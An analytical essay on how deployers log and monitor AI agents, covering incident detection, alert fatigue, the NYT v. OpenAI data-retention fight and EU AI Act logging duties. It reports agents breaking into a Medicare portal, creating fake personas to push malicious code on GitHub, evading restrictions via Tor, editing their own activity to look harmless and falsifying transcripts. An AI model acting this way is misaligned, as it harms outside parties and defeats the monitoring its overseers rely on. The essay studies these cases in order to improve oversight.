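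Services Australia needed a description of the flaw, which was useful whatever had become of the agent, and did not need to find the particular instance that broke in. The portal was old, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected site. For OpenAI, as after the Hugging Face attack, it was useful to identify the model and the configuration rather than the instance.

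Some facts were still unsettled in October. When the government announced the incident, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' contacts with three other government sites appeared entirely normal. Four days later, OpenAI said that agents had tried and failed to get round access controls at one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI could not say how much of that information should have been accessible, and more detailed logs would not settle the question, because the answer depends on the Victorian agency's policies. The government was also still considering whether the Medicare break-in had violated Australian law.

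Anthropic, another AI developer, told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic could not have offered this reassurance if it had kept no transcripts. How much the reassurance is worth depends on how often the search misses cases, as the outside investigators' search at OpenAI did.

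### AISI's test runs

AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It tested seven models over 122 runs. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

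| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

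In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created several fake people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity and found the code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. From the alert, staff knew only that data was leaving by an unusual route. They needed a record of the run to see what the agent was doing, and records of the other runs to check whether more agents had done the same. AISI then worked with GitHub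 to remove what the agent had left there.

The hour measures only how quickly staff responded. The agent may have gone unnoticed for as long as three days before that, since the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Luck also played a part, because the agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions and might have carried on for longer if those restrictions had not been there. Even so, three days is much shorter than the 54 days that may have passed before OpenAI found the Medicare break-in.

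### What a delay costs

Suppose the software company in the school example changes its purchasing instructions, and its agents start to favour an overpriced supplier. Together, the schools lose £240 a day, which the company has to refund. In a worse version, the agents send the supplier more orders each day, so each day's loss is 5% larger than the previous day's.

| When the company finds the fault | Total loss at a steady £240 a day | Total loss if the daily amount grows by 5% |
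|---|---|---|
| After one hour | £10 | £10 |
| After one week | £1,680 | about £1,950 |
| After two months (60 days) | £14,400 | about £85,000 |

The later a decision is changed, the less loss the change avoids (L in the cost test). If the steady fault would otherwise have run for 60 days, finding it after an hour avoids nearly all of the £14,400 loss, and finding it after a week still avoids £12,720. Finding it after the full 60 days avoids none of the loss, though the log might still help the company work out refunds or prevent the next fault.

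The Medicare case differed from both patterns. The agent got its data early one morning, and discovering this the next day would not have undone it. But with each day of delay, it became more likely that somebody with worse intentions would find the same way in. If the daily chance was, for illustration, one in a thousand, the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email added a risk of about 3%. That is a modest risk, but OpenAI could have avoided it by sending the same email sooner.

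OpenAI has since begun monitoring its training runs in real time, with an alarm for unintended internet use. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that staff can now stop the training at once. Kwon said that the new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to warn the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. The alarm evidently did not prevent that break-in, but the delay was much shorter than the earlier 83 days.

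### Why a monitor needs some history

A monitor that looked at each action separately could easily have missed what was happening in both cases. According to Information Age, the Medicare agent had tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it got into the portal. A single refused request is a weak warning because websites refuse requests all the time, and queries to a public statistics service are just as ordinary. But an agent that is refused, tries and fails to get round the refusal, and then tests a different site for a way in is behaving much more like an intruder. A monitor that had tracked those steps together might have given staff a reason to stop the run before it reached Medicare.

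The fake people on GitHub are a clearer example. Anyone may open an account, propose a code change or comment in favour of someone else's proposal, but these actions become deceptive when one agent does all of them under several names. The maintainer saw what looked like different people, but AISI had a record that tied the accounts to a single run. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A monitor that had kept the original could have compared it with the edited version, which was all that the current page would have shown.

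An example with invented numbers shows why a monitor should consider a sequence of actions together. Suppose that one run in 1,000 involves a break-in, and that a certain warning sign is five times as common in those runs as in honest ones. Seeing the sign once raises the probability of a break-in from 0.1% to about 0.5%, which is too low to justify stopping the run. A monitor that assesses each action separately can never get beyond that. If the monitor instead combines three different signs of that strength, and they are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the probability reaches about 11%. Real signs usually overlap, so the true gain would be smaller.

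The monitor does not need a full transcript for this, because a count of refusals, a list of the sites the agent has tried and a note of any accounts it has opened would cover much of what happened in these two cases. The deployer could delete these records when the run ends.

Deleting the monitor's records at the end of each run creates a gap. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. A monitor that starts afresh with every instance would record only a later agent logging in to an existing account, which is unremarkable. To link that account to the earlier agent, the monitor needs a history that is kept for the configuration or the whole evaluation after the first instance stops.

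### False alarms and tired reviewers

More monitoring also produces more alerts, and most of them may be false. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty harmless alerts in a row is likely to pay less attention to the next one, and can miss a real problem as a result.

The size of this problem depends heavily on how rare bad runs are. In a test like AISI's, where 10 of 122 runs were bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would flag nine bad runs and about one good one. If a company ran 10,000 ordinary tasks a day and ten went wrong, the same monitor would flag nine of those and about 100 harmless ones, so about one alert in twelve would be real. Reviewing all the alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 27 hours of staff time a day. AISI's success is therefore weak evidence that monitoring would be as manageable in ordinary use.

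AISI does not give an error rate for the monitoring that caught the Tor traffic, and neither KBC nor Xinhua reports one for OpenAI's new alarm. Without error rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its staff will see a few alerts a week or hundreds a day.

Stored records let the deployer measure these rates and improve them. Suppose the company reads the logs behind its 100 false alerts and finds that 80 came from agents retrying a broken link. It can write an exception for broken links and test the new rule on last month's logs before relying on it. If the rule still flags the nine bad runs, the company is down to 29 alerts a day and about seven hours of review. If the exception would have hidden one of the nine, the company finds this out from the old logs, before the rule can miss a new case. A deployer that kept only a count of its alerts could do none of this, because it would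 not know what had triggered them.

Missed cases are harder to measure because they produce no alert. In the example, the monitor passed roughly 9,900 runs, one of them bad, so a reviewer who read 100 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Known incidents make a more practical test. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and OpenAI could replay the runs behind those notices to see how many its new alarm would have caught. The result would probably overstate the alarm's catch rate somewhat, because the test would leave out any incident that OpenAI's search had also missed.

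Better rules would not have helped with a warning like OpenAI's in late June, which was real but which the on-call staff judged to be minor. According to OpenAI, an internal team had already noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare break-in. Following these up might not have protected the portal, because the agent that broke in had been given a task that involved looking things up online. Still, a deployer can record who reviewed each alert, what they decided and why, and check those decisions against what happened later. If reviewers keep dismissing alerts that turn out to matter, the deployer may need to change who reviews them or when a run has to stop, rather than the alarm itself.

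## OpenAI's stored conversations: what keeping records costs

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it still had months of old runs to search, but its stored ChatGPT conversations have caused it legal trouble. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company first to stop deleting conversations and later to hand over 20 million of them. These were people's chats with ChatGPT rather than logs of agents' actions, but a court could demand a deployer's agent logs in much the same way.

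The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models, and other news publishers have since joined the case. OpenAI relies on *fair use*, a rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The stored conversations matter because the publishers claim ChatGPT can repeat their articles word for word, and fair use depends partly on whether a new product harms the market for the original.

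### From deleting conversations to handing them over

When a user deleted a chat, OpenAI normally erased it from its systems within 30 days. The publishers raised this with the court in January 2025. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked to delete. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would. In *Order*, Wang (2025) then directed the company to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

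That duty ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume deleting new chats. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named.

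Meanwhile the two sides were arguing over how many conversations the publishers could see. In its objection to the eventual order, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations, which leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. To find every chat that mentioned the Times, it would first have to decompress billions of chats. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), these were random consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

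In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She reasoned that chats containing none of the publishers' text can still help to show whether ChatGPT competes with them, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since complied.

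In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter OpenAI added to stop its models from reproducing protected text. Later chats would have been poor evidence of how the models behaved without it.

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, arguing that it had misrepresented its ability to search its data and that it already held outputs in searchable, de-identified form. *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*, by Crane-Newman for the Daily News, one of the plaintiffs, reports that they also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of responses in breach of the preservation order. OpenAI denies both charges. On 4 September all parties asked the judge to rule in their favour without a full trial, which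 Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) calls a critical new phase. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had still not ruled on 2 November, and there was no news of a decision on the penalties either.

OpenAI now uses the 20 million chats in its own defence. In a brief of 23 October, the company says that its expert found only 24 cases of verbatim copying in the whole sample (summarised in PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The court has not tested that figure. It may never help OpenAI, because the publishers want penalties that could bar the company from relying on the sample (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). Stored records give a company little defence if the court doubts that it preserved the rest.

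### Which lessons carry over to agent logs

A court can order a party to hand over an agent's logs, just as it can with chats. It can also suspend a deletion schedule, so a deployer that promises to delete logs after 30 days may be unable to do so. Demands for agent logs would usually be much smaller than the publishers' demand for chats. The publishers wanted to know how ChatGPT behaves in general, which takes a large sample but no names. In the dispute over the school's forty pallets, the parties would need the log of only one run, but it would have to include the school's name to establish whose order it was.

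The privacy reasoning fits agents less well. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) quotes Stein's view that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI and so had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded. A purchasing agent may read emails from suppliers and parents who never chose to share anything with the software company. Stein also relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order that limits who can see the material. A court could also limit the sample and restrict access for agent logs, but removing identifying details would often defeat the purpose of keeping them.

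The Times's own records are a closer parallel to a deployer's. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times’ Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were seeking more than 80,000 logs from an AI tool that the newspaper's staff used. The companies argued that the logs would show lawful uses of OpenAI's models, and the Times replied that the logs were irrelevant to its claim. An organisation that goes to court over somebody else's AI system can therefore have to defend the privacy of its own AI logs.

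### Thirty-day deletion and zero retention

A deployer that keeps no records of its agent may still leave a copy with the company that supplies the model. OpenAI's preservation duty covered data from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. If the school's purchasing agent had run on that service under the standard terms, OpenAI would have had to keep the agent's inputs and outputs from May to September 2025, even though neither the school nor the software company was involved in the lawsuit.

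Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, set out OpenAI's retention terms at the time and which customers the order affected:

| OpenAI service | Normal retention in 2025 | Under the preservation order? | In the 20 million sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | The same, under each user's control | Yes | No |
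| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days | No | No |
| Standard API | OpenAI's logs expire after 30 days | Yes | No |
| Zero-retention API | OpenAI stores no inputs or outputs | No | No |

The last two rows show that the court could override a promise to delete data, but there was nothing to preserve when the promise was never to store it.

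Business customers ask for zero retention mainly because their prompts can contain trade secrets or their clients' data. The lawsuit gave them another reason. Willison thought paying API customers might well switch to providers whose retention terms the order did not affect. OpenAI has since announced plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even its staff can't read them, and to look for safety problems with automated systems. This would protect users from demands like the publishers', but leave much less to read after an incident.

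A deployer can keep logs on its own servers even if the provider retains nothing. This combination is probably best for a company whose agents handle money, because there is only one copy of the records, and the company decides what goes into it and who can read it, subject to any court order.

### The price of storing and reading a million tokens

A run of a million tokens produces about 4 megabytes of text, at roughly four characters to a token. Assume that storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte a month and that a model charges $2 to read a million tokens. Six months' storage of the run then costs

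0.004 gigabytes × $0.023 × 6 ≈ $0.0006

while having the model read it once costs $2, or about 3,600 times as much. Prices vary between suppliers, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If storage cost ten times as much and reading a tenth as much, reading would still cost about 36 times as much as storage. A person would take far longer than a model. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, which at 250 words a minute is 50 hours of reading.

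By Information Age's figures, storing the 50 petabytes of old runs that OpenAI searched would cost about $1.15 million a month at the assumed price. Reviewing them would have cost more than a month's storage by the third day.

A deployer can postpone most of the reading by storing every run and reading only those that someone later complains about. But some of the drawbacks of keeping a record begin as soon as it exists, even if nobody reads it.

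### What cheaper storage does not fix

A full transcript can contain passwords, customer records and the text of every document the agent opened, so a thief may get much more than a history of what the agent did. Keeping logs longer also gives a thief more of them to take. If the software company produces the same number of transcripts each month and deletes them after six months instead of one, a breach exposes six times as many. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much, and that nobody should keep data longer than they need it.

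Staff time is harder to avoid than storage cost. Somebody has to remove passwords from the logs, answer customers who want their data erased, make sure it is deleted, and decide who may open the logs. The time this takes depends more on the number of customers and systems than on the number of gigabytes.

Litigation adds costs that are hard to predict. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim to have spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence. The company that asks for records also pays. The publishers describe a laborious effort to piece together more than 80 million ChatGPT responses. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) puts the Times's spending on AI lawsuits at more than $28 million, including a separate case against the AI company Perplexity. These are the costs of one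 of the largest AI lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to the costs of a small dispute. Still, even a small deployer may need a lawyer to check each log before handing it over.

In the cost test, the expense of finding, checking and handing over records belongs in C. The records can also help or hurt the company's case, and that effect belongs in p × L. OpenAI's 20 million chats may do both, since the publishers can search them for copying and OpenAI can cite how little its expert found. The whole lawsuit shouldn't be counted as a cost of keeping records, because the Times would probably have sued anyway.

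### Two agents under the value test

Suppose the software company runs two agents for its 200 schools. One lays out newsletters and the other pays suppliers. Each agent completes 10,000 runs a year, or 50 per school, and each run uses a million tokens. The company is considering keeping full transcripts for six months. Apart from the storage and reading prices above, every number in the table is invented for illustration, and G, the gain that does not depend on an incident, is set to zero.

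| Per year | Newsletter agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents (N) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the record changes a decision (p) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss avoided each time (L) | $100 | $20,000 |
| **Expected benefit (N × p × L)** | **$50** | **$30,000** |
| Storage | $6 | $6 |
| Reading by a model | $200 (1% of runs) | $2,000 (10% of runs) |
| Staff time | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected cost of breaches and legal demands | $500 | $5,000 |
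| **Total cost (C)** | **$1,706** | **$15,006** |

Keeping full transcripts of the newsletter agent costs more than it saves, and would even if storage were free. It would break even only if each decision the transcripts changed avoided about $3,400 of loss, which is a lot for an error such as a badly placed photograph. Keeping the payments agent's transcripts saves comfortably more than it costs, and remains worthwhile as long as p stays above about 0.15.

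Passing the test does not mean the company should read everything. Having a model read all 10,000 payment runs would add $18,000 a year to the cost, which would be justified only if the extra reading raised p from 0.3 to at least 0.48. It might do so if it caught wrong payments in time to recall the money, but reading old transcripts at the end of the month probably wouldn't.

The least certain entry for the payments agent is the $5,000 for breaches and legal demands. It could represent a 1% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss, but few companies could say whether their chance is 1% or 4%. At 4%, the expected cost rises to $20,000 and the total to about $30,000, which cancels the entire benefit. A company in that position would do better to shorten its retention period or remove sensitive text than to look for cheaper storage.

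### When the records are missing

Keeping as little as possible also has a drawback, because a deployer without records can't easily show that it did nothing wrong or that it took reasonable care. If the supplier produces a signed order for forty pallets and the software company has no log, the company can hardly argue that the order form was misleading.

Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue described this problem in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. The clearest evidence of what data left a company is often the firewall's record of connections to AI services, but she reports that it has frequently expired by the time her team arrives. Some clients take three days to discover that they can't find their logs or never stored them. Others wrongly believed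 they were recording certain events.

Wityak gives no counts, and her firm earns its money from companies that have had an incident, so her examples may make the problem seem more common than it is. They also concern chatbots that employers did not know about rather than agents they chose to run. But they suggest an easy precaution. Once a month, someone at the software company could pick an old order and try to retrieve its log.

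According to Wityak, regulators are unlikely to treat such an incident as bad luck. They ask whether the company's precautions suited the risk, and a company that wrote down why it left out a control is in a better position than one with no explanation. But she has also seen companies record that they needed a control and then never introduce it, which hurt them with regulators and insurers. She advises companies to write down the reason for the delay and a date for reviewing it. A deployer that decides against full logs could record the calculation above as its reason, along with a date for reviewing the decision.

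It is much riskier to delete records once a dispute is likely than never to have created them. Under US federal rules, a court can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. Each side in the Times case has accused the other of destroying evidence. It is therefore safer for a deployer to set a deletion schedule before anybody complains, and the deployer needs a way to suspend it when a dispute becomes likely.

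The Medicare break-in shows the risk of keeping logs for only a short time. OpenAI may not have found the break-in until 54 days after it happened. If the company had deleted the logs of its internal runs after 30 days, as it did with API logs, the record would already have been lost. Where a law such as the EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period, a deployer can keep its logs for longer but can't delete them sooner.

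### Recording less

A deployer does not have to choose between full transcripts and nothing. Each kind of partial record has a different weakness:

| What the deployer keeps | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Explaining an error that nobody expected | They expose the most confidential material and cost the most to read |
| Summaries | Seeing what kind of work the agent did | They may omit or misstate the detail in dispute |
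| A random sample of transcripts | Estimating how often something happens | The disputed run is probably not in the sample |
| Consequential actions only | Proving what the agent bought, sent or deleted | Somebody has to decide beforehand which actions matter |

Keeping summaries instead of full transcripts saves less money than it seems to. If a model writes the summary afterwards, it has to read the run first, which costs $2 in the example, while storing the full text for six months costs a fraction of a cent. The agent could write its own summary more cheaply as it finishes, but the record would then be the agent's own account of what it did, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face put false entries in their transcripts. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to use summaries, because the company can delete the customer's documents and keep a line about what the agent did with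 them.

Sampling works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If OpenAI's expert is right, ChatGPT copied text verbatim in about one conversation in 830,000. A random sample of a million chats would contain 1.2 such cases on average, and would have roughly a 30% chance of containing none. Twenty million chats are enough for a fair estimate of the rate, if the search caught every case. For the payments agent, with five bad runs in 10,000, a 1% sample would miss all five about 95% of the time.

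A log of consequential actions is usually the best value. For the payments agent, it would record each payment, the receiving account, the invoice number and any change to the agent's permissions. If that takes 2,000 tokens per run, a model can read all 10,000 runs for $40 a year instead of $20,000. But the log would leave out steps that look harmless. The agents in the Hugging Face attack built their message board through a service they were allowed to use for installing software, and few people would have listed a software installation as consequential. Someone reading the log might also learn that the agent paid the wrong account without learning why.

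For the payments agent, it therefore makes sense to keep both kinds of record, perhaps the log of consequential actions for a year or more and full transcripts for 90 days. Ninety days would have been long enough in the Medicare case. After an incident, a complaint or a legal demand, the company would stop deleting both records for the runs concerned. For the newsletter agent, a list of what it sent and to whom is enough, and the list is worth keeping only if it costs less than the $50 a year it might save.

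## The EU AI Act: when the law requires logs

In the calculations for the newsletter and payments agents, the company could choose whether to keep logs. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 removes that choice for AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. These systems must record events automatically, and the organisations responsible must keep the logs for at least six months.

Suppose the software company starts selling to schools in Ireland and adds an agent that ranks applicants for teaching posts. Under the Act, the company would be the *provider*, because it sells the system under its own name. Each school would be a *deployer*, because it uses the system under its own authority, even though the company runs the agent.

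### What the Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act (European Commission online copy) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For the hiring agent, the company has to work out for itself which events matter.

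Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires the provider to keep the logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the hiring agent runs on the company's servers and the school sees only a ranked list, the school may have no logs to keep. The school would be wise to secure access to the company's logs by contract, because it may need them in a dispute with the company.

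### From a log to an incident report

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs after sale. Some of this data may come from deployers. Article 26(5) requires the school to monitor the agent and pass relevant information to the company. If the school has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must also tell the authorities and stop using the agent.

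Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The deadline is shorter in the most serious cases, such as a death. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminates against older applicants could qualify. By comparison, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in after documenting it internally.

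These duties should raise p, the chance that a record changes somebody's decision, because they oblige people to act on what they find. But the 15 days for reporting an incident start only when the company or, where applicable, the school becomes aware of it. If both rarely read their logs, they may breach their monitoring duties, but they also delay the company's reporting deadline.

### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

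A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. Most office agents would fall outside both groups.

| What the agent is for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
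| Marking exams or deciding admissions | Yes | Annex III covers these uses in education |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III covers access to essential services |
| Filing job applications by date of arrival | Probably not | The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk |
| Buying paper, paying suppliers or laying out newsletters | No | Annex III lists none of these uses |

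In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends high-risk status to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The company therefore couldn't avoid the duty by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third sort the scores. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the draft is not binding and that the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

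Classifying systems by intended purpose works for the hiring agent, which would cause harm by doing its job badly, but it works much less well for the incidents at OpenAI. The Medicare agent's job was to look up a spending figure, which is not an Annex III use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. The Act also largely exempts testing before a system reaches the market. Its logging duty would probably have covered neither incident, although both caused harm outside the company.

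The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but these will probably have little effect before the later dates, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems only start then.

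Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Correcting an instruction about units would hardly count, but replacing the underlying model might. If it does, many agents would soon lose the exemption, because companies replace models often, though a company could keep an old model to avoid the duty. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

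### One system, thousands of instances

The logging articles apply to the *system* and do not mention individual running copies. The closest guidance is the Omnibus's explanation of the exemption for older systems, which distinguishes an "individual unit" from its "type and model". If one unit was on the market in time, other units of the same design are also exempt. This rule has a different purpose, but it suggests that thousands of instances of one configuration count as one system. If so, the system's lifetime would continue after each instance ends, and the company would still have to keep the logs of deleted instances.

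Two draft standards fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft international standard on logging in general. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated its own draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment in May 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026. The European versions are due in mid-2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. Once the EU formally cites a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

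CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's working to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both checks concern the configuration. A log could show that every ranking came from version 4.2 of the hiring agent without showing which instance produced which ranking.

That would be little help to a rejected applicant. Suppose the company runs 5,000 instances in a season, one per applicant and 40 at a time. If the entries carry only a time and a version number, an investigator who looks up the two minutes in which the agent assessed her will find the actions of 40 instances mixed together. Giving each instance its own identifier and recording it in every entry would fix this. With 200 entries per instance and 36 characters per identifier, the identifiers would take up 36 megabytes and cost less than a tenth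 of a cent a month to store at the price assumed earlier. If several instances handle one application, the log also needs a case number to connect them.

The ISO/IEC draft lists a "source identifier" as a possible part of a log entry, but this may refer to a component, a user or the whole system. The draft requires a link between related entries only where it is feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. For a hiring agent, one of the main risks is unfair treatment of an individual, so the company would struggle to argue that the link is unnecessary. Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, which is difficult to provide without knowing what the agent did in their case. The law therefore probably leads to separate records for hiring, although it does not explicitly require them. For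 a system that controls a lift, a log for the whole system might be enough.

Even a well-labelled log of the agent leaves out what people did with its output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused roles or ineffective oversight. A log might show that a head teacher approved the ranking, but not that she believed somebody else had already checked it. The paper's legal argument is weaker than its practical one, because Article 12 doesn't mention roles or delegation. But the school must still monitor the agent, and it could not do that well from a record of the agent's actions alone.

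The Commission must still publish guidance on monitoring after sale, including a template for the provider's plan, which the Omnibus requires by 2 September 2027. Its list of subjects for further guidelines includes Articles 12 and 26 but not Article 19, which sets the provider's six-month minimum. The Omnibus also names "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies for the bodies that certify systems. That entry helps determine who may assess an agent, but it does not make the agent high-risk.

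### Why companies may log too little

The payments agent loses the company's own money when it goes wrong, so the company has good reason to log it. When the hiring agent wrongly rejects someone, most of the loss falls on the applicant, who is not the company's customer and may never learn that an agent was involved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hiring agent goes wrong four times a year and that each time a log has a one in four chance of changing what happens next. When it does, the company saves €1,000, applicants save €6,000 and other organisations that use the same model save €1,000. The log costs €4,000 a year.

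| Who gains from the log | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|
| The company | 4 × 0.25 × €1,000 = €1,000 |
| Applicants | 4 × 0.25 × €6,000 = €6,000 |
| Other users of the model | 4 × 0.25 × €1,000 = €1,000 |
| Total | €8,000 |

The log is worth twice what it costs, but the company would lose €3,000 a year by keeping it, because most of the benefit goes to people who don't share the cost. This *external benefit* is the main economic reason to make logging compulsory. It also supports the Act's choice of systems, since in many of the uses listed in Annex III, a mistake mainly hurts someone other than the company or its customer.

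Making the company compensate applicants works better alongside a duty to keep records than in place of one, and the Act backs that duty with fines. If the company had to cover applicants' full losses, its own benefit from the log would rise to €7,000 and it would keep the log without being told to. But an applicant has to prove what happened, and the log may be her best evidence. A company that expects the log to help her win could save money by not keeping it.

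The argument is weaker for the €1,000 that goes to other users of the model. The Act requires the company to keep its logs, but doesn't require it to publish them or share them with competitors. Other companies benefit only if the company tells the model's developer about the fault, or if the authorities pass on what they learn from incident reports.

It is also uncertain how far companies' logs would fall short if the law did not require them. OpenAI kept billions of old runs without the AI Act compelling it to. The shortfall would probably be larger at small companies and for details that matter mainly to outsiders, such as why an agent rejected a particular applicant.

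### Compliance costs and personal data

A legal duty to keep logs adds to the work of record-keeping, because the company has to justify its logging as well as do it. The ISO/IEC draft calls for documentation of how the company chose which events to log, how accurate its timestamps are and what happens when the log's memory fills up. The draft also notes that logging can slow a system down. The Omnibus lets smaller companies document their systems in a simplified form, which should reduce the paperwork, but they still have to decide what to log.

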